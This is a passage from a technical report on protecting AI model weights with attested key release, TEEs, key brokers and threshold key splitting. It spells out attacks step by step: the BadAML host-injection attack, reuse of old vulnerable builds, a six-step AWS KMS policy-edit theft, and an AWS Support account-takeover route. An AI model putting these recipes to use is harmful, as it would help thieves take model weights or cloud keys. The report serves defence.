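The owner of a valuable model has fewer programs to manage than such a platform does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed loader to need few changes, so exact hashes seem the better choice for protecting weights. Anthropic's planned loader nevertheless relies on signatures from a build server, which makes the server's signing key almost as sensitive as the weights.

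Hash pinning still depends on a signing key, because someone has to authorise changes to the list. In C8s, an operator's key signs each change, and a thief with that key could add the hash of a malicious program. The owner could find the new entry by comparing the list with an earlier copy. That comparison would not reveal a program signed with a stolen release key, because signing it does not change the policy.

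### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for release policies. The manifest identifies a model's weights and specifies the accepted software measurements and the hardware evidence a server must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign it, so someone who steals only the builder's signing key cannot produce a valid manifest.

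The broker must already know which manifest to apply, as OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Valid signatures alone are not enough, because anyone can create two keys, write a lenient policy and sign it twice.

Siddique also ran the format's public example. The broker released a key when the request contained the approved measurement, then refused a second request because its measurement was not on the accepted list. The example uses no model weights or TEE. It runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

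OPAQUE supplies 91 conformance tests with the format, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests at the format's four levels (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The tests cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. OPAQUE's own software passed all of them.

These results show that the software applies its rules correctly to the inputs in the tests. Another developer could use the same tests to check whether a different broker makes the same decisions. But the processor evidence in the tests leads back to synthetic root certificates, so a broker could pass all 91 tests and still mishandle a real certificate from AMD or Intel. The tests also don't cover cryptographic verification of GPU evidence at all, which is a serious omission for protecting weights because they are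 on the GPU most of the time.

According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also tried the protocol on real hardware. It tested an H100 GPU and, separately, confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These tests are better evidence that the protocol works in practice, but little evidence of how it withstands an attack, because nobody was attacking the machines. Running the public example does not repeat the hardware tests. Pogorelec advises builders to test the machine they plan to deploy the model on.

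### Several containers with one measurement

The example policy treats the measurement as covering everything on the server, but in a Kubernetes cluster it may cover much less. C8s can run a whole node (one machine in the cluster) as one confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures the node's firmware, kernel and file system when the node boots, before Kubernetes has assigned any containers to it.

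Two pods on that node therefore have the same attestation even if they run different programs. Confidential AI, which develops C8s, explains in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* that a broker that checked only the launch measurement would let any pod on an approved node fetch a secret intended for another pod. Kubernetes tracks which pod is which, but the broker can't rely on that information because C8s treats the cluster's control software as a possible attacker.

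It might seem simplest to measure each container as it starts. Intel TDX has registers for measurements made after launch, and software adds to a register R as follows, where ‖ joins two pieces of data:

R_new = SHA-384(R_old ‖ data)

The final value depends on every container that has started on the node and the order in which they started. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rejects this method for shared nodes because a verifier would need the node's complete history. The method is more practical when a virtual machine runs only one pod, and C8s includes a component that does this on TDX.

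For shared nodes, C8s had to create a separate workload identity in software. A program on the node checks each container's image hash and command line against a signed list before letting the container start. The broker releases a secret only when the pod's running containers match a single entry on the list and that entry grants access to the secret. The command line matters because its options can change how an inference program behaves. In an example from Confidential AI, a pod that runs the right image with the wrong options receives the encrypted weights but no key.

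C8s releases the key only after all the main containers have started, but Kubernetes can run preparatory containers before them. A preparatory container that waits for the key will wait forever and block the whole pod.

Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware does not sign this workload identity. Their certificate service relies on an inventory program on the node, and any process that takes over the program's network port can vouch for a pod it does not run. The list also omits some settings, including the special privileges Linux can give a container. All the containers share one kernel, so a kernel exploit in one pod could expose the weights in another. Asad and colleagues therefore recommend giving each customer separate nodes.

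Yang and colleagues put the pod's identity in the signed evidence. In their dstack-capsule system, an agent on the node hashes the pod's identifier together with a hash of its full specification, including its images, commands and environment variables. The processor signs the result whenever a pod requests evidence. The agent gets the requesting pod's identity from the kernel, so a program in one container should not be able to pose as another.

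This binds the identity more tightly than C8s does, but the processor still signs whatever the agent supplies, so the broker has to trust the agent, just as it has to trust the guest software to supply a genuine public key. Yang and colleagues support that trust by measuring the agent's configuration and then permanently blocking new privileged pods from the node.

The alternative is to give each pod its own virtual machine, as the Confidential Containers project does. Yang and colleagues object that this project attests the guest operating system but not the container image. Their objection seems too broad, because NVIDIA's flow uses the project's software and also collects evidence about the workload and the runtime policy. An owner can extend attestation to the container image by measuring a policy that names the permitted images.

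Estimates of the extra memory this needs range from a few hundred megabytes per pod (Asad and colleagues) to about two gigabytes (Yang and colleagues). Either figure would matter to a company running dozens of small services on one machine, but hardly matters for a model with two terabytes of weights, whose owner can reserve entire virtual machines for it and avoid the problem of shared nodes.

### Configuration supplied by the host

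A virtual machine also receives information from the host that its software measurement may not cover. When an operating system starts, it usually reads ACPI tables, a standard set of data structures that describe hardware, to learn how many processors, memory regions and devices it has. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor normally supplies these tables. Some contain small programs, written in a language called AML, that the operating system's kernel runs.

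Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *BadAML*, showed that a malicious host can use these programs to take control of a confidential virtual machine. Their attack on Linux works as follows:

1. The host adds a table containing malicious AML to the ones it passes to the guest.
2. The guest's firmware hands the table to the approved kernel.
3. The kernel runs the AML while setting up a device that does not exist.
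4. The AML overwrites part of a startup script in the guest's encrypted memory.
5. The altered script gives the attacker a command shell with full privileges.

Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the guest's own kernel makes the changes. Attestation does not reveal it either, because the kernel and the startup script were genuine when the machine measured them. The measurement therefore matches the policy, and the broker sends the key. An attacker with full privileges inside the guest could then read the key or the decrypted weights.

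Takekoshi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Linux and Windows, but they had to load the malicious table from inside the guest because they did not control the cloud hosts that ran their test machines. Meyer (2026), in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, describes how the developers of Contrast, Edgeless Systems' confidential computing software, carried out the full attack from a host they did control. Their AML searched the guest's memory for a 16-megabyte test file in steps of 8 megabytes, then changed the file's first four bytes. This proved that the host could write to encrypted memory, although the target was simpler than a production server because the developers had planted the file to make it easy to find.

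One remedy is to measure the tables. The Contrast security advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, lists Contrast's AMD SEV-SNP platforms as vulnerable and its Intel TDX platform as unaffected. On TDX, the guest's firmware records the tables in the measurement register RTMR 0.

This helps only if the policy specifies a value for RTMR 0. Yang and colleagues include it among their checks. On TDX, the C8s tool that obtains administrator credentials compares the launch measurement and the other three registers, according to its package description. A tool that skips RTMR 0 needs some other protection against malicious tables.

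Specifying the value is difficult because the tables change with the amount of memory, the number of processors and the attached devices, and each combination needs its own policy entry. Someone also has to inspect every accepted table for harmful code. In their slides, Takekoshi and colleagues ask who could audit tables that come from an untrusted cloud, and how. AMD recommends either measuring or sanitising them. Meyer replies that the open-source project AMD points to is not ready for production, and that cloud companies generally do not offer it.

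Turning off ACPI would stop the attack, but the guest could then fail to find its additional processors and devices. Contrast instead adopted a kernel sandbox, proposed by Takekoshi and colleagues, that stops AML from reading or writing encrypted memory. AML can still reach unencrypted memory, which the host controls anyway.

Takekoshi and colleagues tested their sandbox on 18 configurations of confidential virtual machines from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It stopped the attack without disrupting legitimate AML. Each memory access by AML took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but these accesses are few and happen mostly at startup. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), a proposed patch for the Linux kernel, takes the same approach.

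The policy can also check for the sandbox easily, because a kernel with the sandbox has a different measurement from one without it. The owner can accept the new kernel and refuse the old one without examining any tables.

### Bringing back an old build

The owner has to both add the new kernel's hash to the list and remove the old one. If the old hash stays, the policy still accepts the vulnerable version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the resulting attack "bring your own vulnerable enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

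The attacker obtains the old software image, which may be easy because the image contains no secrets. The attacker then starts it on a genuine processor with current firmware and requests the key. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the hash is on the list, so the broker sends the key to the TEE. Channel binding does not prevent this. The attacker then uses the known flaw to read the key from inside the TEE.

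In the example policy, 7c90 could be the hash of the previous build, kept so the owner can go back if the new build fails. But once someone finds a security flaw in that build, the owner should delete the hash from the policy immediately, even though any server still using the build will then be unable to fetch the key after a restart. An owner who relies on signatures can block old builds in a similar way by putting a version number in each signed image and requiring a minimum version, as the example does for firmware.

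Deleting the hash prevents only future releases. If an attacker has already extracted the data key, re-encrypting the weights under a new key does not protect copies of the old file.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners to remove a program's access to the key whenever they retire the program, even if they know of no flaw in it. This is sensible because researchers may find a flaw later, when nobody remembers that the old hash is still on the list.

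### Approved software that can export the weights

The current build may also be unsafe, and a matching measurement would not show this. Siddique points out that an approved program with an export function still has that function after attestation.

An inference program might have an administrative command that saves the loaded model to a network drive. The command would be useful for ordinary hosting, and a reviewer might overlook it. The server would then still meet every condition in the example policy, but anyone able to issue the command could take the weights.

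The host handles all of the TEE's communication with the outside world, so an attacker who controls the host can send malformed data to the programs inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list possible targets, including the software that looks up network addresses, the software that contacts the key service and the code that reads the model file. A bug in any of these could let the attacker run code inside the TEE. The launch measurement would not change, because it records only what the machine loaded at startup.

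Such a bug could be anywhere in a large amount of code, including the Linux kernel, the container software and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image, adding only what the program needs and auditing whatever cannot be removed.

Even a careful review of the source code can miss an attack on the build process. An attacker who controls the computer that compiles the program can insert malicious code before anyone calculates the hash. If the owner then approves that hash, the broker follows the policy and releases the key to the compromised program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk by Aumasson and Merino, who found that build utilities for TEE software were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. Someone with access to the network could have replaced those utilities. Rebuilding the program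 independently and comparing the results can expose such tampering.

The policy can also limit what an approved program does. In dstack-capsule, each pod's specification lists the network destinations the pod may contact. The signed evidence includes a hash of that specification, so an owner can refuse the key to a server whose configuration allows other destinations. When C8s runs a whole node as one virtual machine, it does not block or encrypt connections to ordinary external addresses, so a compromised program could send the weights to an attacker's server.

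## Who runs the key broker, and who can change its rules?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone allowed to edit the release policy can technically decrypt the model. An editor can obtain the key without breaking a TEE or forging evidence, by approving the hash of a program that copies the weights, starting that program in a genuine TEE and requesting the key like any other server. On some key services, an editor can delete the attestation condition and fetch the key from a laptop.

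The model owner therefore has to trust everyone who can edit the policy, everyone who can grant that permission, and whoever controls the machine that holds the wrapping key. The number of people involved depends largely on where the key broker runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three options:

| Where the broker runs | Whom the owner must trust | What a stolen administrator account gives away | What the owner has to build |
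|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The provider and the administrators of the owner's cloud account | The power to rewrite the policy, and so the data key | Little more than the policy |
| The owner's own machine | The staff who run that machine | A cloud account gives away no key, but an account on the broker gives away everything | Key storage, a secure connection and a verifier |
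| Inside a TEE | The chip vendor, the broker's software and whoever approves its policy | Nothing, unless the account can also approve a policy or a new version of the broker | Key storage that survives restarts, and a verifier |

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, but the provider has physical and network access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. An owner who adopted attested key release to avoid trusting the provider would still be trusting it with the key.

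### A policy edit on AWS

Suppose an owner stores the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key in Amazon's cloud, AWS, and keeps the wrapping key in its Key Management Service (KMS). The servers use Nitro Enclaves, AWS's own isolated environments. A sample policy from AWS lets a server's account use the key only if the evidence contains a particular image hash. An attacker who steals an administrator's password could get around this condition as follows:

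1. Search the account's storage and copy the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.
2. Look up which KMS key wrapped the data key.
3. Replace that key's policy with one that also lets the stolen account decrypt, with no attestation condition.
4. Ask KMS to unwrap the data key.
5. Decrypt the weights on any computer.
6. Put the old policy back.

The first five steps follow an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The attacker never interacts with a TEE. According to AWS, KMS encrypts its reply with the enclave's public key when the request includes an attestation document. In step 4, the attacker leaves the document out and receives the key in plaintext. Step 6 hides the change from anyone who looks only at the current policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. The log would record step 4, but the attacker may have the weights before anyone reads it.

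Step 3 takes a single call. According to AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*, the caller needs one permission and must belong to the account that owns the key. An owner can therefore make the attack harder by keeping the key in a separate account from the weights and servers, and giving that account very few administrators. Someone who steals a server administrator's password then gets only encrypted files, but the administrators of the key's account can still edit the policy.

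If the owner never writes a policy, the attacker may not need step 3, because AWS's default policy gives the owning account full access to the key, including decryption. AWS suggests removing decryption from that general permission, but an administrator who keeps the remaining permissions can still change the policy to add it back.

### Locking the policy on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

The AWS call has no option to make a policy permanent. By default, KMS rejects a new policy that would stop the caller from changing it again. An owner can switch off this check and lock everyone out on purpose, but according to AWS's *Default key policy*, an owner whose key has lost its only administrator can regain access through AWS Support.

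An attacker inside the company might use the same route. *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024) describes a key that only one user, Bob, can administer. Alice, another administrator of the account, deletes Bob's user and changes the account's phone number to her own. She then tells AWS Support that the key has lost its administrators by mistake. Support asks her to create a new user, phones her to confirm the request and gives the new user control of the key. Wittig suggests restricting who can change the account's contact details. AWS may have tightened the procedure since then.

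Microsoft Azure's Secure Key Release service lets owners lock a key's release policy. The owner attaches the policy when creating the key, and Microsoft's *az keyvault key* lists an option to make it immutable. Nobody can change the policy after that, according to *KeyReleasePolicy interface*, so a stolen administrator account can't be used to carry out step 3. But the owner can't remove the hash of a vulnerable build either. To retire the build, the owner has to create a new wrapping key with a new policy, wrap the data key again and delete the old wrapping key.

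Even with the lock, an owner who hosts a model on Azure this way still relies on Microsoft for the server, the verifier and the key. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* and *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* both state that the key release service accepts results only from Microsoft's own verifier.

Owners should also be careful with Microsoft's introductory sample policy, which requires an AMD confidential virtual machine that meets Azure's standards but no particular software measurement. Any program running in such a machine would satisfy the policy, although the requester also needs an account with permission to release the key.

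Azure releases the key stored in the vault, whereas AWS KMS keeps the wrapping key and returns only the data key. If an owner uses one Azure key to wrap the data keys of several models, one compromised server could unwrap them all. Using a separate wrapping key for each model avoids this.

Google's equivalent is Confidential Space, which runs containers in confidential virtual machines. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* works through an example in which a company called Primus owns a model and another, Secundus, runs it. Primus sets a condition with three main parts:

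- The virtual machine runs a supported, production version of Confidential Space.
- The container has the exact hash and storage location that Primus approved.
- The container runs under Secundus's service account.

If Google's verifier confirms all three, the container receives a token that lets it read the model from Primus's storage. If Secundus substitutes a different container, Google rejects the request. The example controls access to a stored file and doesn't release a separate decryption key. It also doesn't lock the condition against changes. The person who sets up Primus's side needs administrator rights over both the condition and the storage, so a thief with that account could bypass the condition and read the model directly.

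Leaving out the first part of the condition would be a serious mistake. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, production versions have support labels such as "STABLE", while debug versions have none. NCC Group (2025), a security company that audited the system, found that an access rule that doesn't check for these labels could let a debug version reach resources on AWS.

### Moving the broker out of the provider's hands

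If the broker runs on the owner's own machine, an attacker who has only the cloud account can't edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this setup eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but someone who breaks into the owner's machine could still do so unless several people must approve each change. That attacker might also be able to read the wrapping key from memory.

The owner also takes over work from the cloud provider. The broker has to accept outside connections, often over the internet, and check evidence correctly. An owner can use a cloud company's verifier instead of writing one. Google Cloud, for example, signs its attestation results in a standard token format that outside services can check. Google then doesn't hold the key, but it still decides which machines count as genuine.

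Running the broker inside a TEE protects the wrapping key from the people who operate the machine. The main difficulty is storing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some confidential virtual machines have no persistent storage and no repeatable source of secret random numbers from which to recreate a key. On such a machine, the broker can keep the key in encrypted memory and never shut down. If it stops and no other copy of the key exists, the weights can't be decrypted. A backup prevents that, but the owner must then protect another copy of the key.

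### Two ways to pass on a key in C8s

C8s, the cluster design by Asad and colleagues, runs its broker in a TEE but does not store the weight key there. The broker, the Certificate Distribution Service (CDS), gets the key from the model owner in one of two ways.

In wrapped brokering, which is the default, the owner runs a deposit service that holds the data key, so the owner can refuse any release. The CDS checks a server's evidence against the policy, then forwards the evidence to the deposit service, which checks it again. The deposit service then encrypts the data key with the server's public key, and the CDS passes along the encrypted key, which it cannot read.

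Direct brokering is for owners whose key service cannot encrypt a key with a server's public key. The owner's key service checks the CDS's attestation and sends it the data key, which the CDS forwards to the server. An attacker who controls the CDS can read every key passing through it until someone notices, but can't recover keys from earlier transfers. Asad and colleagues say most cloud key services need direct brokering. AWS KMS can encrypt its reply with an attested public key, but AWS documents this only for its own Nitro systems.

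The deposit service protects the key from a compromised CDS only if it checks the software measurement against a list the owner controls. If it checked only that a genuine chip had signed the evidence, the CDS could forward a request from a TEE running the attacker's program. The deposit service is therefore a second key broker, and building it takes much the same work as running a broker on the owner's machine.

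Asad and colleagues also describe a simpler arrangement in which the owner uploads unencrypted weights and the platform encrypts them. The owner then has to trust the platform with a readable copy.

### How NVIDIA divides the duties

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns control over a deployment to separate parties. The ones that matter most for the weights are:

| Party | Controls | Should not have |
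|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the workload image and the approved measurements | Control of the customer's servers or data |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network and storage | Unencrypted weights, model keys or readable TEE memory |
| Supplier of confidential-computing software | The guest image and the attestation components | Unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Expected measurements, the release policy and the settings of the key service | Control of the servers, by default |
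| Customer who supplies the data | Approved users, inputs and data retention | Unencrypted weights or model keys |

A version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential virtual machines says that the software supplier should have no production keys unless it also runs the key-release service. NVIDIA does not specify which company acts as the key-release authority. If the platform operator is that authority, its administrators can approve their own software for their own servers, and the division between the two parties no longer protects the weights.

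NVIDIA excludes a compromised key-release administrator from the threats its design covers. The model provider decides which measurements to approve, but the key-release authority controls the broker's copy of the list and could add a measurement the provider hasn't approved. A broker that accepts only policies signed by the model provider, as the Weight Custody Manifest requires, would prevent this as long as the authority can't replace the broker's software.

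### Two owners without a third-party broker

An owner can also send the key straight to the server. Li, Ma and Yan built a service for two parties that don't trust each other or the cloud (*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, 2026). One party owns an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model for a particular task. The other is a client with confidential prompts.

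The adapter's owner and the client connect separately to the same confidential virtual machine, and each checks the machine's evidence against its own policy. The owner then sends the adapter's decryption key over one connection, and the client sends prompts over the other. Each policy controls only its own party's secret, so someone who tampered with the client's policy could expose the prompts but would not obtain the key.

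Li and colleagues ran the service on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud. Both parties' checks succeeded in all 144 sessions, across 12 restarts. On another machine, an automatic update changed three entries in the guest's boot menu, and the verifier withheld the key even though the processor's firmware was up to date. This was a useful test because the change was unplanned, although it wasn't an attack.

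The adapter's owner effectively becomes the key broker. The owner's verifier has to be available whenever the server restarts, and someone has to update the policy after every legitimate software change. The service did all its protected work on the CPU, so an owner who wanted to use the method for a large model on GPUs would have to check the GPUs' attestation evidence too.

### Bugs in brokers and verifiers

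A well-guarded policy does not protect the weights if the verifier accepts false evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a key service checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker can replace the approved program with a malicious one and still pass attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, gives the example of a verifier that downloads AMD's root certificate for every check instead of keeping a known good copy. Such a verifier might accept a fake certificate from someone who controls the network.

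The dcap-qvl library had a similar flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-22696*, which GitHub rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. On Intel processors, a program called the quoting enclave signs the evidence. The verifier downloads a signed description of the genuine quoting enclave to detect fakes. Before version 0.3.9, dcap-qvl did not check the signature on that description, so an attacker could supply a false description, sign evidence with a fake quoting enclave and have the library accept it. The flaw affected everyone who used the library to verify Intel evidence, and the only remedy was to upgrade.

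Trustee, the open-source broker in NVIDIA's flow, has had two serious flaws. One let an attacker who intercepted an attestation result change it without detection, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-51997* (2024). The result contained the public key for checking its own signature, so the attacker could insert a different public key, alter the result and sign it again with the matching private key. Version 0.8.2 fixed this flaw.

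The later flaw allowed the same kind of policy edit without a stolen password. OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025) reports that before version 0.15.0, Trustee did not check whether someone changing the attestation policy was an authorised administrator, so anyone who could reach that part of the service could rewrite the policy. OSV scores the flaw's severity at 8.7, rating its impact on integrity as high and on confidentiality as none. This rating understates the danger for a broker that guards model weights, because an attacker who gets unapproved software through attestation may then receive the key.

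If a verifier has accepted forged evidence, its records will show an ordinary successful request, so even after an upgrade the owner can't use them to rule out an earlier theft.

### The broker's first key

A broker that runs in a TEE can check other servers, but someone has to check the broker first. In C8s, the operator does this once, by hand:

1. The operator installs the CDS, and its first copy generates a signing key inside its TEE.
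2. The operator obtains evidence from one copy and checks it against the chip vendor's certificates and the expected software measurement.
3. The operator signs the first list of approved software and uploads it to the CDS.

When a new copy of the CDS starts, an existing copy checks that the new copy's measurement matches its own, then encrypts the signing key to it. The operator's check therefore covers all later copies until the CDS software changes. But the TEE around the broker does not help if someone steals the operator's own key, which signs changes to the list.

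Someone who steals the CDS's signing key can issue false certificates and impersonate approved servers, but Asad and colleagues say the thief cannot decrypt past traffic or read the memory of other TEEs.

### Outages and offline brokers

If the CDS fails, running servers continue to work until their certificates expire, but new servers can't join the cluster. Short-lived certificates exclude a bad server sooner but give the operator less time to repair the CDS. C8s runs two active copies of the CDS to make an outage less likely. If every copy stops at once, the signing key is lost and the operator has to repeat the manual check. The weight key is not lost, because the CDS never stored it.

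For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key broker offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker with a stolen password couldn't reach the broker at any other time. A broker that keeps its key only in a TEE's memory would have to stay switched on, but the owner could still disconnect it from the network.

Keeping the broker offline helps less when servers restart often. If one server loads the model once a week and the broker is online for ten minutes each time, attackers can reach it for about 0.1% of the week. With 1,000 servers that each restart once a month, the broker would have to handle about 33 restarts a day. The owner could group planned restarts together, but a server that crashed would have to wait for the next connection or for someone to bring the broker online. This approach therefore suits a small,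 stable deployment better than a large commercial service.

### Legal orders to cloud providers and chip vendors

A government might order a company to use access the company already has. US national security letters demand records and forbid the recipient from telling the customer, and the US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that a cloud provider under such an order could capture data through the hypervisor, the network or firmware updates.

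Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider that runs both the servers and the key service has the technical access to decrypt the weights. The idea that a government could use a national security letter to force the provider to decrypt them is speculative. Such a letter demands records, which is much narrower than an order to alter firmware, and the number of letters issued is not evidence that any of them involved a TEE or an AI model.

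The post's argument about chip vendors is even more speculative, as its author acknowledges. It depends on Intel and AMD keeping the root secrets of the processors they sell, and on a government being able to force them to disclose a processor's signing key. The author thinks an attacker would need both this key and the cloud provider's cooperation to defeat a TEE completely. Attested key release might fail more easily, because forged evidence would be enough to get the data key from the broker, and the attacker would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights.

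Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the post, takes a more favourable view of the technology and sees its purpose as making compelled disclosure too difficult technically. If the owner runs the broker, a government that wants the key from it has to approach the owner, who at least learns of the demand. But if someone forged attestation evidence with a vendor's key, the owner might never find out.

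## What does splitting the key among several holders add?

With a single key broker, someone who steals the right administrator account, finds a bug in the broker or serves its operator with a legal order may get everything the broker holds. A threshold scheme removes that single target by having the owner divide the key among n holders. Any t of them can use the key together, but fewer than t learn nothing about it. The holders could be teams within one company, separate companies or servers in different countries.

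Splitting a key among several holders is different from giving each of them a full copy. If five holders each have a full copy, the owner is unlikely to lose the key by accident, but a thief has to rob only one of them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* contrasts this with checking a computation, where extra operators help because a single honest one can expose a wrong result. Each extra operator who holds a full copy of a secret adds a point of failure, as Secret Network found in 2025 when researchers used forged evidence to obtain the master seed of its test network.

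### Shamir's scheme with three holders

Most of the systems below use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share a secret among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can use their points to redraw the line and find the secret, but one person can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

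The arithmetic uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime, here 17. Suppose the secret is 11 and the dealer picks 5 at random as the slope:

f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

- Holder 1 receives f(1) = 16.
- Holder 2 receives f(2) = 21, which leaves 4.
- Holder 3 receives f(3) = 26, which leaves 9.

Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret, f(0), by multiplying each share by a coefficient and adding the results. The coefficients depend only on which holders take part:

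λ_1 = 3 ÷ (3 − 1) = 3/2 and λ_3 = 1 ÷ (1 − 3) = −1/2

Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves 1. The coefficients are therefore 27, which leaves 10, and −9, which is equivalent to 8. The sum is:

10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232 = 13 × 17 + 11

The remainder is 11, the secret.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16, and if the secret were 12, the slope would be 4. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so holder 1 can't use the share to tell which secret is more likely, even with unlimited computing power.

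A real system uses a prime large enough for a 256-bit key. For a higher threshold, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a parabola when three holders must cooperate.

The dealer and whoever combines the shares still see the whole secret. The dealer poses little risk if it is the model owner, who already has the original weights. The machine that combines the shares is a bigger risk.

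### Threshold decryption

If the secret is a private key, the holders can decrypt with it without ever putting it together. ElGamal encryption allows this because it works with powers of a fixed number g. Let s be the long-term private key and P = g^s the public key. To wrap the data key D, the owner picks a random number r and stores two values:

c_1 = g^r and c_2 = D × P^r

Anyone who knows s can compute c_1^s, which equals P^r, and divide c_2 by it to get D. In the threshold version, each holder i has a Shamir share s_i of the private key and returns only a partial result, d_i = c_1^(s_i). The recipient combines the partial results using the same coefficients as before:

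d_1^(λ_1) × d_3^(λ_3) = c_1^(λ_1 s_1 + λ_3 s_3) = c_1^s

The shares from the previous example also work with g = 8 and arithmetic modulo 103, because the powers of 8 then repeat every 17 steps. The private key is 11, so the public key is 8^11 mod 103 = 23. If D = 9 and r = 3, the owner stores c_1 = 100 and c_2 = 14.

- Holder 1 returns 100^16, which leaves 34.
- Holder 3 returns 100^9, which leaves 93.
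- The recipient computes 34^10 × 93^8, which leaves 13, and then 14 ÷ 13 = 9.

The recipient now has the data key, 9, but not the private key, 11. To work out a holder's share from its reply, the recipient would have to find which power of 100 leaves a remainder of 34. That takes seconds with numbers this small but is infeasible with the much larger numbers real systems use.

Threshold decryption is most useful when one long-term key wraps the data keys of several models. The holders send a server partial results instead of their shares of the long-term key, so a compromised server learns one data key. With the shares, it could decrypt all the models. The cryptography company Zama runs its decryption service for blockchain data this way. No party has direct access to the private key, and a minimum number of parties, such as 9 out of 13, must take part in each decryption.

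The holders must also know which data key they are unwrapping. In plain ElGamal, an attacker can multiply c_1 by g^k and c_2 by P^k, for any k, to get a pair that looks new but contains the same D. A server approved for one model could disguise another model's wrapped key this way and ask the holders to open it. Stronger schemes prevent this by tying each wrapped key to a label, such as the model's name, with a proof that the holders check. Standards for threshold schemes are still in preparation. At a 2026 workshop, research teams previewed their submissions to NIST's call for such schemes.

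### How holders check the server

In the attested version, each holder acts as a key broker. It sends the TEE its own nonce, checks the evidence against the release policy, and encrypts its share or partial result to the TEE's public key. The TEE then combines t replies.

Each holder has to check the evidence independently. If a coordinator checked the evidence once and told the holders to release their shares, an attacker who controlled the coordinator could collect every share. The scheme would then protect the shares only while they were in storage.

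*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind. EigenAI is an AI service whose answers outsiders can check by rerunning the request. To keep users' data private, the operator encrypts each request and answer with the application's public key before publishing them. Several key services hold Shamir shares of the private key. If someone disputes an answer, a group of verifiers reruns the request, each in its own TEE. The key services check each TEE's evidence and its freshness, then send their shares over attested TLS connections. Each TEE rebuilds the private key in memory, decrypts the request, runs the model and erases the key.

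The design protects prompts and answers, not weights, but a model owner could release a weight key in the same way. Because verifiers receive key shares instead of partial results, every verifier in a dispute rebuilds the whole private key. An attacker who can read the memory of just one of their TEEs can therefore decrypt everything encrypted with that key. Alves and colleagues limit the damage by changing the key periodically and refusing to rebuild retired keys.

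The holders can also be the servers themselves. Each server in a rack from the computer maker Oxide has one share of a secret that unlocks the rack's storage. When a server starts, it fetches enough shares from its neighbours over attested connections to reach the threshold, K. Stone explains in *Has anybody seen my keys?* that the shares are stored unencrypted on the servers' drives, so a thief needs at least K drives to recover the secret. This works well against the theft of a few drives, but not of the whole rack.

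### Designs that still rely on one key holder

Several developers have promised to split the key but still keep it in one place. One is EigenLabs, the company behind EigenAI, which also makes EigenCompute, a service that runs applications in TEEs. EigenLabs planned a version of EigenCompute's key service for early 2026 in which two thirds of the operators would have to cooperate, but EigenCloud's *EigenCompute KMS* still lists it as in development. For now, EigenLabs runs a single key server in Google's cloud. According to EigenCloud's *Security and Trust Model*, EigenLabs has access to the keys and could in theory decrypt customers' secret settings.

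The situation is similar at Phala, which develops dstack, open-source software for running containers in confidential virtual machines. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes two ways to protect the root key from which the key service derives every application's keys. In one, the first server generates the root key and copies it to the others after checking their evidence. This keeps the key available as long as one server survives, but an attacker needs to compromise only one server to get it. In the other, the servers hold Shamir shares of the key. The paper says that both have been developed, but Phala's *Glossary* lists shared generation of the root key as a future feature.

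Lit Protocol, which provides signing and encryption to other companies' software, moved away from splitting keys. Its older network divided keys among several servers, which had to coordinate on every operation. Lit said this coordination made the network slower, more expensive and harder to scale, and replaced the network with a design that handles each request in a single TEE. These drawbacks matter most for a service that signs transactions all day.

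### Releasing the key and changing the policy

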